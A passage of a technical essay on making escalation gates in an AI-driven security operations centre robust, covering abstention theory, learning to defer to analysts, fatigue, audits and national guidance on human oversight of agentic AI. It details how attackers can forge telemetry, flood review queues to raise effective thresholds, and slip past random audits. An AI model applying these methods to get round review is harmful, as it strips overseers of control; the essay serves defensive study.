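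The trade-off doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions, so it should apply to telemetry. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the proof holds the attacker's behaviour fixed. An attacker who learns that the system now escalates inputs from some region can aim elsewhere. Extra abstention still can't help such attackers cause unreviewed mistakes, but it may not hinder them either. The definition of adversarial error also leaves out the work of reviewing altered inputs, so it doesn't count the harm done by an attacker who floods the analysts with them.

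Al Makdah and colleagues found the same trade-off for images of handwritten digits. For one of their classifiers, raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the abstention region from nothing to about a tenth of the input space. Raising it from 0.95 to 1 expanded the region to the whole space. If a SOC tightens its threshold in response to an attack, a small change could likewise send most cases to analysts.

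### Arbitrary inputs, judged in batches

Many robustness results cover only small changes to genuine inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows any inputs, chosen by an attacker who knows the classifier, the training data and the algorithm. It shows that a guarantee then requires both abstention and a batch of unlabelled new cases. If a system judges each case in isolation, an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely. In a batch, a thousand near-copies of an unusual login look suspicious even if each looks normal alone.

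The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier, then searches for a second one that agrees with it on the training data but disagrees on many of the new cases. It abstains wherever the two differ and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. C-MADF also uses disagreement, but between two policies fixed in advance, so an attacker can defeat the check by getting those two to agree. Rejectron can search for another classifier that disagrees on the attacker's inputs.

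The guarantee limits the sum of the mistake rate on new cases and the abstention rate on cases like the training data. With n training cases, the limit is roughly √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of the set of candidate rules. This is the size of the largest group of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. If d is 10 and n is 100,000, the limit is about 1%. The abstention rate on new cases can exceed the normal rate, meaning the rate on cases like the training data, by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the normal rate is 5% and the distance is 0.30, the system may escalate up to 35% of new cases.

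Telemetry meets these assumptions only in part. A SOC can examine a day's alerts together, which would help it find patterns the system missed, but an intruder may be gone by then. The main guarantee also requires that one rule from the candidate set gives the correct answer for every case. The night-time administrator login violates this, because identical logs can come from the administrator or a thief. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that if the best rule has a small error rate η, no method can guarantee errors and abstentions below the order of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%.

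### Attacks mixed into a stream of cases

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) models a system that must respond to each case immediately, over T rounds. In each round, either a clean case arrives from a fixed distribution or an attacker inserts a case. The system predicts one of two labels or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Every wrong prediction counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the case was clean. The system never finds out which cases the attacker inserted.

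Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve the original bounds. Their system keeps every rule consistent with the labels so far. For a new case, it considers the rules that would remain after each possible label. If both groups are still large and varied, it abstains, and otherwise it predicts the label with the larger group. A wrong prediction therefore eliminates a substantial part of what remained possible, which limits the number of mistakes. If the system knows the distribution of clean cases, then for any setting β > 0

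$$\text{mistakes} \le \frac{d\,\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}, \qquad E[\text{clean abstentions}] \le \frac{2T}{\beta}$$

For 100,000 cases and a VC dimension of 10, the limits are as follows.

| β | Most mistakes possible | Limit on expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 2 |

These limits hold however many cases the attacker inserts, and even if the attacker adapts to the system's behaviour. They get much worse when the system doesn't know the clean distribution. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) showed that learning is still possible for every set of rules with a finite VC dimension, if the attacker chooses all the inserted cases beforehand. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off, which for the same 100,000 cases allows about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 abstentions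 on clean cases, ignoring constant factors.

An intruder who can see which machines go offline can adapt the attack as it proceeds. Blanchard and colleagues give a guarantee against adaptive attackers for linear classifiers, but one term in its bound grows with the fifth power of the number of inputs. C-MADF's policies have 256 inputs, and 256⁵ is about a trillion. For a linear classifier with that many inputs, the bound would exceed the number of cases any SOC could handle.

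Assumptions about labels are another obstacle. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects some of Goel and colleagues' arguments and adds random labelling errors, but only for rules that compare one number with a threshold. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows arbitrary labels and adaptive attackers. The guarantee then limits how many more mistakes the system makes than the best single rule. For 100,000 cases, one setting keeps extra mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs each to the order of 2,000, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the set of rules.

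Montasser's method acts on agreement between two rules, but it chooses them differently from C-MADF. It uses pairs called brackets. If the labels are 1 for "isolate" and 0 for "leave alone", one rule b⁻ in the pair is reluctant to isolate and the other, b⁺, is eager. The pair brackets a target rule h if

$$b^-(x) \le h(x) \le b^+(x) \quad\text{for every case } x$$

Whenever the reluctant and eager rules agree, h must agree with them. The method weights many such pairs of rules by their past mistakes, chooses one pair at random for each case, and abstains when the two rules in that pair disagree.

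The Red and Blue policies resemble the reluctant and eager rules, but C-MADF's training doesn't ensure that the correct decision always lies between theirs. If it did, their agreement would prove that they were right, even on manipulated telemetry. A forged log that leads both policies to overestimate the chance of an intrusion can put the correct decision outside the range between their decisions.

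The feedback in these models also differs from what a SOC receives. In the standard model, the system learns the correct label after every case, and in a harder version it learns the label only when it predicts. A SOC mostly learns the correct label when the system abstains and an analyst reviews the case. If the system wrongly leaves an intruder alone, nobody may ever correct it. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) points out that the history may contain inserted cases, which matches the threat of poisoned logs, but Goel and colleagues still assume that the labels on those cases are correct.

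These models do not penalise abstaining on inserted cases. If an attacker inserted 10,000 ambiguous alerts, the system could escalate every one without affecting its measured performance. The guarantees therefore protect much better against wrong agreement than against induced disagreement.

### Why detecting manipulation is hard

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing altered evidence is closely related to reaching the right decision despite the changes. Suppose a detector classifies an original input correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version of it within a distance ε. Tramèr uses the detector to build a classifier that never rejects and is right about every version within ε/2.

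When the detector rejects an altered input, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search must succeed because the original, which the detector accepts, is within that distance. Any input it finds is at most ε from the original, so the detector's label for it is correct. The search is usually too slow to run, but a strong detector still contains the information needed for a strong classifier.

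A SOC can check an ambitious claim about a detector by comparing the classifier it implies with the best one known. Tramèr considers a hypothetical detector with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Such a detector would imply a classifier with 90% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255, when the best known classifier had about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time, and later attacks completely defeated many of those detectors.

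The proof works for any measure of distance, including the number of telemetry channels altered. A gate that reliably catches manipulation of up to 20% of channels would therefore imply that a classifier exists that withstands manipulation of 10%. If a vendor claims to have such a gate but its policies fail when an attacker alters 5% of channels, the gate's test was probably too easy.

Tramèr counts rejecting an unaltered input as an error. By this definition, a gate that escalates 30% of ordinary cases has an error rate of at least 30%, so such a gate doesn't imply that an especially good classifier exists. Frequent escalation can therefore provide protection that the policies lack, but only by reducing coverage.

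### Conformal guarantees and certified calibration

Conformal risk control limits the average rate of unreviewed mistakes if the labelled and new cases are exchangeable. An attacker who chooses new cases after seeing how the gate behaves breaks that condition. In Li's tests on network traffic, even random changes to the features pushed a conformal method far below its target.

If the new cases are within total variation distance d_TV of the labelled ones, the rate of unreviewed mistakes can rise by at most d_TV. A SOC that wants a limit of 1% and expects a distance of at most 0.005 can therefore set its threshold for 0.5%. With 1,000 labelled cases, this reduces the number of unreviewed mistakes it can accept on them from 9 to 4. If the distance could be 0.01 or more, this method can guarantee 1% only by escalating everything.

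Another repair uses limits on what the attacker can change in each case. For labelled case i, let ℓᵢ(x̃, θ) be 1 if the system would act wrongly without review on the altered version x̃ at threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The robust method replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss that any allowed alteration could cause:

$$\ell_i^{\max}(\theta) = \max_{\tilde{x}\ \text{allowed}} \ell_i(\tilde{x},\theta)$$

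The rest of the calculation stays the same. The limit on average loss still holds because the original cases are still exchangeable and no allowed attack can cause a loss above the maximum.

The ten cases in the opening section show how this can affect coverage. The highest score among their mistakes was 0.60. Suppose the SOC wants no unreviewed mistakes on these cases, and an attacker can raise or lower any score by a limited amount but can't change the system's decisions.

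| Largest change in score | Threshold needed | Coverage without an attack | Coverage if the attacker lowers every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just above 0.60 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.10 | Just above 0.70 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.25 | Just above 0.85 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.35 | Just above 0.95 | 20% | 0% |

Protecting against a change of 0.10 does not reduce attack-free coverage here, because the scores of right and wrong decisions are far apart. Protecting against a change of 0.25 reduces it only slightly, but lets an attacker force the system to escalate everything. The guarantee does not prevent this because it limits only unreviewed mistakes.

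Trying every allowed alteration to a neural network's input is usually impractical. Searching for the worst attack doesn't give a guarantee, because a better search might find a worse one. The method therefore needs a proven upper limit on the loss. One way to get this is to restrict how steeply the score can change with the input, as Al Makdah and colleagues did when training their digit classifiers. If a score can change by at most half as much as its input, an input change of 0.1 moves it by at most 0.05.

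The ETS doesn't currently have this property. One of its terms is the share of stored states within a fixed distance of the current one, so a tiny change to the case can move many stored states inside or outside that distance at once. The recommended action can also switch abruptly. A SOC would have to replace such terms with smoother ones, or assume that an attacker can set them to any value in their range.

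Certified calibration uses the same kind of limit to bound how much an attacker can worsen calibration. If the decisions stay the same and no score can move by more than η, the Brier score can rise by at most 2η. Suppose a system scores every case at 0.90 and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. An attacker lowers the scores of right decisions to 0.85 and raises those of wrong ones to 0.95. The Brier score rises by about 0.02, from 0.09 to 0.11, well within the certified maximum rise of 0.10 for η = 0.05. But a gate with a threshold of 0.92 accepted nothing before the attack and now accepts only wrong decisions.

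The same attack raises the expected calibration error, measured with ten equal bins, from 0 to 0.23. A SOC should therefore check which measure a certificate covers. A small certified change in the Brier score rules out large average distortions, but an escalation gate needs a limit on the mistakes that go unreviewed at its threshold.

Robust conformal methods and certified calibration both require the SOC to state how much an attacker can change. For C-MADF, this means setting the Shadow-Jitter limits, which a real intruder might exceed.

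### Training the gate on attacks

*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on escalation and a defence. In the system it studies, a separately trained function called the rejector assigns each case to a model or one of several experts. An untargeted attack makes the rejector assign cases to an unsuitable handler, while a targeted attack sends them to a particular expert, perhaps one who makes many mistakes or earns a fee for every case.

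The defence, SARD, trains the rejector on possible attacks. For each training case, it searches for the small input change that most alters the rejector's comparison of the handlers, and adds a penalty for that alteration. The rejector therefore learns to make choices that small changes can't easily reverse. The table gives the whole system's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts.

| Condition | Ordinary training | SARD |
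|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack steering cases to expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Attack steering cases to expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Attack steering cases to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD loses 5.8 percentage points of accuracy when there is no attack and gains 32.6 under the untargeted attack. Its use raises average accuracy if attackers alter more than about 15% of cases. They probably alter far fewer, but mistakes on those cases matter more. If each one is ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, SARD is worth using once attackers alter more than about 1.7% of cases.

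SARD reduced ordinary performance less on another task, finding objects in photographs. It lowered the standard accuracy measure from 44.4 to 43.9 without an attack, but raised it from 9.7 to 39.0 under the untargeted attack. For predicting house prices, SARD did not measurably reduce performance on clean data. The loss of ordinary performance therefore depends heavily on the task, and a SOC would have to measure it on its own cases.

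The experiments leave out two problems that matter for cyber defence. The attacker alters only the rejector's input, so the experts still judge the original. In a SOC, an analyst may be looking at the same forged logs that the system receives. The targeted attacks also steer cases towards experts rather than the model, so they resemble induced disagreement more than wrong agreement. Montreuil and colleagues prove that minimising SARD's training loss leads towards the best allocation under attack, but they do not prove that this allocation will be good enough.

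C-MADF's gate is a formula with two thresholds, so it has no rejector to train. A SOC could replace it with a learned gate whose inputs are the ETS, the terms of the ETS, the divergence and the type of action, and train that gate on simulated Shadow-Jitter attacks. The SOC should hold back some kinds of attack for testing, since a gate can learn to resist only the attacks it was trained on.

### Different models and independent evidence

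Zhang and colleagues suggest using a different kind of model for each policy, such as a neural network and a set of decision trees, so that the policies might share fewer mistakes. They have not tested this. By the earlier calculation for two policies that are each 90% accurate, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to 0.25 would lower the error rate among agreed decisions from 6.0% to 3.8% and raise the disagreement rate from 9% to 13.5%.

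The benefit of using different model families against an attacker depends on whether a change that fools one family also fools the other. In Galil and El-Yaniv's tests, attacks planned on networks with a different design from the target's did less damage, but still a lot. Using different families would also make disagreements harder to interpret, because they could come from differences between the models as well as from differences in reward.

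No choice of model helps when the evidence is indistinguishable from harmless activity. If an intruder deletes the only record of a password theft, neither a neural network nor a decision tree can detect it.

A separate detector might help with inputs that neither policy has encountered. Goldwasser and colleagues built an unsupervised version of Rejectron, which needs no labels and can work alongside any classifier. It looks for pairs of rules that agree on the training data but disagree on many new inputs, and abstains on the inputs where they disagree. When the training data contained only lower-case letters and the new data mixed upper and lower case, it kept high accuracy and rejected mostly capitals. In a SOC, it might catch a new type of controller or a crude forgery.

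A detector that escalates unusual inputs would be less useful against an intruder who imitates an administrator, because that activity is meant to look familiar. It would also escalate harmless new activity, so a SOC that installed 200 new controllers might have to review most of the alerts from them until it retrained the system. Fisch and colleagues found that rejecting unusual inputs can make calibration worse, so the SOC should recheck calibration with the detector in place.

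Evidence that the attacker can't alter offers more protection. Zhang and colleagues assume that at least one trustworthy source of telemetry always remains, but C-MADF gives that source no special role. The policies receive a summary that mixes all the channels, so forged values on many channels can outweigh the true value on one. The system also can't identify which channel is trustworthy.

A security operations centre (SOC) could choose in advance a data source that does not rely on the machines being monitored, such as a network tap, which copies traffic as it passes. If a compromised workstation reports 10 connections a minute while making 500, the tap will still record 500. The SOC could escalate whenever the tap and the host logs differ by more than a set amount, or when the tap data alone suggests an intrusion.

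Suppose a check based on the tap flags 70% of intrusions and 2% of harmless cases. An intruder who controls every host log can't lower the 70% detection rate by editing those logs. To avoid the check, the intruder has to change the traffic, perhaps by copying files slowly enough to look normal, which gives defenders more time. Tramèr's result doesn't rule out this improvement, because it compares detection and classification for the same set of possible changes, and a protected channel makes that set smaller.

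Fujiyama and Shamim's hardened policy, which gave protected evidence a special role, stopped every forgery in their study but confirmed few genuine findings. A SOC with few protected sources should therefore expect to escalate many real attacks that it could previously have handled alone.

### Escalating when any check fails

C-MADF already escalates if either the ETS or the divergence crosses its threshold. A SOC can add the detector and the protected channel to this rule, so that the system acts without human review only when a case passes every check. If the existing thresholds and policies stay the same, adding a check can only move decisions from the system to human review, so it can't increase the number of unreviewed mistakes, whatever the attacker does. This guarantee covers missed intruders as well as needless disruption only if the checks also apply to decisions to take no action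 on a machine.

The protection a check adds depends on how much it overlaps with the others. Suppose three checks flag 60%, 50% and 40% of manipulated intrusions, and 2%, 3% and 5% of harmless cases. The next table compares escalating after any failed check with escalating only when at least two fail.

| Rule | Manipulated intrusions escalated | Harmless cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Any check fails, checks independent | 88% | 9.7% |
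| Any check fails, checks overlap completely | 60% | 5% |
| At least two fail, checks independent | 50% | 0.3% |

Three checks that read the same forged logs are likely to behave more like the second row than the first. A SOC choosing its next check should prefer one that uses a different source of evidence, even if that check is less accurate on its own.

The any-check rule also makes it easier for an attacker to induce disagreement, because only one check has to fail. If a manipulated harmless case has a 30% chance of failing each of three independent checks, it has a 66% chance of reaching an analyst.

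## Running the rule with human analysts

Escalation prevents a mistake only if an analyst reaches the case in time and decides better than the system would have. C-MADF checks neither condition. The ETS and the policy divergence measure how uncertain the system is about a case, so a case with a low ETS goes to a person even when that person is more likely than the system to get it wrong.

### Learning to defer

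Research on learning to defer models the expert's mistakes as well as the machine's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, study a system that either decides a case itself or passes it to an expert, where a mistake by either counts as a loss. The rule with the fewest expected mistakes defers when

$$P(M=Y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)$$

Here M is the expert's decision and Y is the correct one. The left side is the chance that the expert is right about a case like x, and the right side is the chance that the system's best option is right.

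Suppose the system is right 60% of the time about the night-time login with a valid password, and an analyst who sees the same logs is right 55% of the time. The system should keep that case. It should pass on an alert from a new industrial controller if it is right 90% of the time about such alerts and an analyst who can phone the plant engineer is right 98% of the time. A gate with a confidence threshold of 80% would instead pass on the login and keep the controller alert.

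The analyst's advantage often comes from knowledge outside the logs. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed SOC staff, who attributed most false alarms to legitimate activity that had triggered a correctly working rule. To dismiss such an alarm, an analyst has to know what is normal in the organisation.

To train a system that defers, Mozannar and Sontag give a neural network one output for each action and one more for deferring. The outputs are positive and sum to one. For each past case, training tries to minimise

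$$-\log p_Y - \mathbb{1}[M=Y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term falls as the network puts more weight on the correct action. The second falls as it puts more weight on deferring, and counts only if the expert was right. If a is the expert's chance of being right, the best output for deferring is a/(1 + a), and the best output for each action is its probability of being correct divided by 1 + a. Choosing the largest output therefore follows the rule above. For example, isolating a machine might be right with probability 0.7 and leaving it alone with probability 0.3. If the analyst is right 80% of the time, the outputs for isolating, leaving alone and deferring are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the system defers. If the analyst is right only 60% of the time, they are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so the system isolates the machine.

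An operator can't always infer the analyst's accuracy from these outputs. The network's design allows an output of 0.6 for deferring, which would imply an accuracy of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 150%. Alves, Leitão and colleagues note in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) that later work found this loss to give poorly calibrated estimates of the expert's accuracy.

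A simpler approach is to train the classifier alone, estimate the analyst's accuracy separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste a classifier's limited capacity. Suppose most of a SOC's alerts come from industrial controllers, and analysts always get those right. A simple classifier trained on every alert may fit neither the controllers nor the office computers well. Training it jointly with the deferral rule would leave the controller alerts to the analysts and let the classifier fit the office computers properly.

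Alves and colleagues argue against using joint training in practice because it leaves the classifier worst at the cases that usually go to people. If analysts are off duty or overloaded, the system has to decide those cases itself. An attacker who can flood the queue can overload the analysts deliberately, so I think this is the stronger argument for a SOC, which should train its policies on every kind of case.

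### Sharing out limited time

Alves and colleagues also account for the different costs of different mistakes and the limited number of cases each analyst can handle. In their system, DeCCaF, a classifier estimates the probability of fraud in each alert. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about the alert, and training it requires only one analyst's decision per past case. An optimiser then assigns each alert in a batch to the classifier or a particular analyst, keeping the total expected cost as low as the analysts' capacities allow. The SOC can change those capacities every day without retraining either model.

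In tests on bank fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. The result depends on how well the simulation reproduces human error.

The same idea lets a SOC rank the cases in its queue by the expected loss avoided per minute of review. This is L(q − h)/t, where q is the probability that the system is wrong about a case, h is the probability that the analyst is wrong, L is the loss from a mistake, and t is the review time in minutes.

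| Case | System wrong | Analyst wrong | Cost of a mistake | Minutes | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login with a valid password | 40% | 35% | 50 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Alert with a missing record | 20% | 2% | 50 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Alert from a new controller | 10% | 1% | 500 | 20 | 2.25 |

A queue sorted by the system's uncertainty would put these cases in exactly the wrong order.

A SOC needs data on its own analysts to estimate h. Jalalvand and colleagues (2025) built a deferral method for SOC alerts that uses reinforcement learning to update its rule as analysts give feedback. They tested it on two public network traffic datasets. Such a method could learn which alerts analysts handle well, but it would also learn from their mistakes and from any habit of closing alerts quickly when the queue is long.

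### Analysts who tire

An analyst's accuracy also changes during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If SOC analysts cleared harmless cases at the same rates, they would wrongly act on 173 of every 1,000 in the early morning and 283 in the late morning. Security work may tire people differently, so a SOC should measure how its own analysts' accuracy changes over a shift.

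Mou and colleagues add a memory to the deferral rule. They use a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. It receives each case along with whether the expert was right the last time the system could check. They tested it on sequences of 50 small photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three people who had labelled such images.

| Expert | Ordinary deferral | With memory and feedback | With memory, no feedback |
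|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The figures show the combined accuracy of the human and machine. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest could be due to chance.

The last column is encouraging for a SOC because feedback on analysts' decisions often arrives late or never. Most of the gain came from learning when in a session each person tends to do badly, so a table of accuracy by hour of shift might capture much of the benefit. Feedback mattered more when an expert departed from the usual pattern, adding about 0.6 points during a temporary 15-point drop in one annotator's accuracy.

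An attacker can also exploit a gate that escalates fewer cases as analysts tire, by flooding the queue in the morning so that the system makes more decisions without review in the afternoon. A SOC should limit how far the gate can adapt. Mou and colleagues also want experts to be able to override the system, and warn that employers could misuse records of each person's mistakes to monitor staff.

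### A flooded queue

Suppose C-MADF makes 10,000 decisions a day and escalates 3% of them. At ten minutes each, the 300 reviews take 50 analyst hours. If an attacker induces enough disagreement to raise the rate to 12%, the 1,200 reviews take 200 hours.

Ten analysts who each spend six hours a day on reviews can together handle 360 cases a day. During the flood, the backlog grows by 840 cases a day and reaches 2,520 after three days. Once the attack stops and escalations return to 300 a day, the team can clear only 60 backlogged cases a day. Catching up takes another 42 days, and an attacker could start again long before then.

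Delays begin well before the team reaches its limit. For one analyst with a separate queue, random arrivals and widely varying review times, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait as

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times t$$

where t is the average review time and ρ is the share of the analyst's time that reviews take up. At 300 cases a day across the team, ρ is 83% and the average wait is 50 minutes. At 342 cases, ρ is 95% and the wait is over three hours. Raising the escalation rate from 3% to just 3.4% nearly quadruples the delay. A shared queue would shorten both waits, but the wait would still climb steeply near full capacity.

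Real intrusions are delayed along with the decoys. If 20 of the ordinary 300 escalations are intrusions and analysts take cases in random order, they will reach only about six of them on the first day of the flood. They could instead review all 1,200 cases at three minutes each, but they would make more mistakes, and fewer of the cases would be worth escalating.

Zhang and colleagues propose shrinking the queue by grouping escalations that share a root cause and attack phase. Repeated disagreements about the same suspected cause would become one incident with accumulated evidence. If all 900 extra cases came from one manipulated log, an analyst might dismiss them together in half an hour. But a careful attacker would vary the apparent cause, or hide a real intrusion in a group that analysts have already dismissed.

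They would then rank the groups by how far the policies diverge, how critical the affected machine is, and how long the disagreement lasts. An attacker can use decoys to produce a large, lasting disagreement, which would rank ahead of an intrusion on which the policies differ only slightly. A machine's criticality is harder to fake, provided the SOC takes it from its own inventory and not from telemetry, so I would give it the most weight.

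### The fatigue budget

Zhang and colleagues suggest a fatigue budget that would cap this workload by postponing lower-risk disagreements. Analysts may well make better decisions if they know the queue is limited.

During a flood, however, the review budget raises the effective escalation threshold. With room for 360 of 1,200 cases, the system sends only the top 30% for prompt review. The divergence threshold may still be set to 0.5, but perhaps only cases above 0.8 reach a person that day. An attacker can therefore raise the effective threshold by flooding the system, without touching C-MADF's code or configuration.

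The consequences depend on what happens to the other 840 cases. Suppose the SOC chose its thresholds so that 1% of the system's own decisions are wrong, which is 88 of the 8,800 it accepts during the flood. If the system also acts alone on the postponed cases and gets 20% of them wrong, that adds 168 mistakes. Selective risk then rises to 256 out of 9,640, or 2.7%, and any guarantee the SOC had for 1% no longer applies.

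A SOC could keep the budget and reduce this problem by setting a separate limit for each group of machines, so that a few compromised ones can't use up the whole allowance. It could also reserve some of the budget for postponed cases chosen at random. If 20 of 900 postponed cases were real intrusions, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 75% of the time, and an alert analyst could then reorder the queue. Hitting the budget should raise an alarm, because a sudden rise in disagreement may be the first visible sign of an attack. Anyone testing the ETS against simulated attackers should leave the budget on.

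### What to do while a case waits

While a case waits for an analyst, the system can leave the machine as it is, take a reversible step such as blocking new connections to outside addresses, or carry out the recommended action and let the analyst undo it later.

Suppose an intruder causes 40 units of loss an hour, and isolating a healthy machine causes 20. Restricting outside connections prevents 80% of the loss from an intruder and causes 3 units an hour if the machine is healthy. The table gives the expected loss for each hour of waiting.

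| Chance of an intrusion | Hold | Restrict connections | Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 3.1 | 19.6 |
| 30% | 12 | 4.5 | 14 |
| 90% | 36 | 7.5 | 2 |

The reversible restriction is the best option at intermediate probabilities of intrusion, where most escalated cases should fall. It also makes a long queue less dangerous. At a 30% chance of intrusion, the expected loss from a three-hour wait is 13.5 with the restriction in place and 36 without it.

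Reversible steps have limits. Reconnecting a machine doesn't recover data that an intruder has already copied, and a pump controller may not tolerate even a brief loss of contact. A saboteur could also exploit these steps by inducing disagreement about 900 healthy machines, which would get them all restricted at a cost of 2,700 an hour. A SOC should therefore cap how many machines the system can restrict at once, and decide in advance which ones the system should never act on without approval.

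### Approval at machine speed

Security agencies disagree more about where in the process people should supervise autonomous agents than about whether they should. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It mainly concerns agents built on large language models, whereas C-MADF uses small networks, but isolating machines in a water plant is not a low-risk task for either kind.

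The same guidance recommends a control much like C-MADF's. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it advises "consensus controls", in which several agents must agree before an action goes ahead, combined with human approval in higher-risk systems. Human approval is important because agents that read the same telemetry can agree on the same mistake.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will replace. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the advice's three levels of oversight: a person approves each action first (human in the loop), a person watches and can intervene (human on the loop), or nobody reviews the actions (human out of the loop). The NCSC wants the choice of level to depend on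 the harm an unexpected action could do. For higher-risk uses, it recommends human oversight together with technical limits and named people responsible for the agent. It also suggests starting in office hours and keeping the ability to halt an agent immediately.

The argument against requiring approval is that it takes too long. According to The Record, the NCSC says attackers who use AI can cut reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes, which could overwhelm traditional defences. An intruder who needs only minutes will have finished before an analyst with a 50-minute queue opens the case. Computer Weekly describes the NCSC's plans for agents that may not need human intervention to find weaknesses and defend against them. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) adds that scale is also a problem, because companies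 will soon run thousands of agents.

Speed is also a reason for caution. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. Defenders also have less freedom to automate than attackers, because they have to keep their machines running, while an attacker can risk crashing them. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* likewise holds that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers.

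C-MADF mixes two of the NCSC's levels, with a human in the loop for escalated cases and out of the loop for the rest. A human on the loop for the accepted cases couldn't usefully watch each decision, because at 9,700 a day the system makes one about every nine seconds. They could instead watch totals, such as the number of machines offline, and stop the system if the totals look wrong.

Sorting actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it settles much of the question of when to involve an analyst. The system can restrict an office computer's connections within seconds and tell an analyst afterwards. Isolating a pump controller can wait for approval, unless the plant's operators have agreed in advance that an intruder there would be worse than an outage. Actions that are both urgent and irreversible are harder to decide, and no escalation threshold makes them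 safe.

### Auditing the decisions nobody reviewed

Analysts label only the cases they review, so mistakes among accepted cases can stay hidden. If both policies agree to leave an intruder alone, the decision is logged as a routine success and may become training data.

The remedy is to have analysts check a random sample of accepted cases. The sample size depends on how many mistakes the SOC will allow in the sample. The table gives the size needed to show, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of accepted decisions are wrong. The last two columns give the chance that a system with a true error rate below 1% passes the audit.

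| Mistakes allowed | Cases to audit | Analyst hours | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | Passes if true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 50 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 79 | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 105 | 39% | 87% |
| 4 | 913 | 152 | 52% | 96% |

These sample sizes come from the earlier bound for guaranteeing an error rate. In the first row, a system with a 1% error rate would have a 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05 chance of making no errors in 299 cases. This audit is the smallest and takes about as long as a normal day's escalations, but a system with half the permitted error rate would usually fail it. Unless the SOC expects a true rate far below 1%, it should plan for around 900 cases. At 30 cases a day, the audit would last a month and take five analyst hours each day.

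A SOC can also sample risky actions more heavily, if it then corrects for this by weighting each observed result in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the sample. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard correction for a different problem, in which a system learns from incomplete records what information to give each expert.

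Suppose the system accepts 200 isolations and 9,500 decisions to leave a machine alone. Analysts check half of the isolations and find five mistakes, then check 2% of the other decisions and find one. Dividing each count by the fraction checked gives an estimated total of 5 ÷ 0.5 + 1 ÷ 0.02 = 60 mistakes, or 0.6% of accepted cases. Without this correction, the estimated rate would be six mistakes in 290 checks, or 2.1%. The corrected estimate is imprecise because the one mistaken decision to leave a machine alone counts as 50. Finding a second would raise the total to 110, or 1.1%.

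Audits are poor at catching a careful intruder. If 10 of a day's 9,700 accepted cases come from an intruder, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 27% of the time, and the analyst still has to recognise it. The SOC therefore also has to test with staged attacks, for which it knows the right answer.

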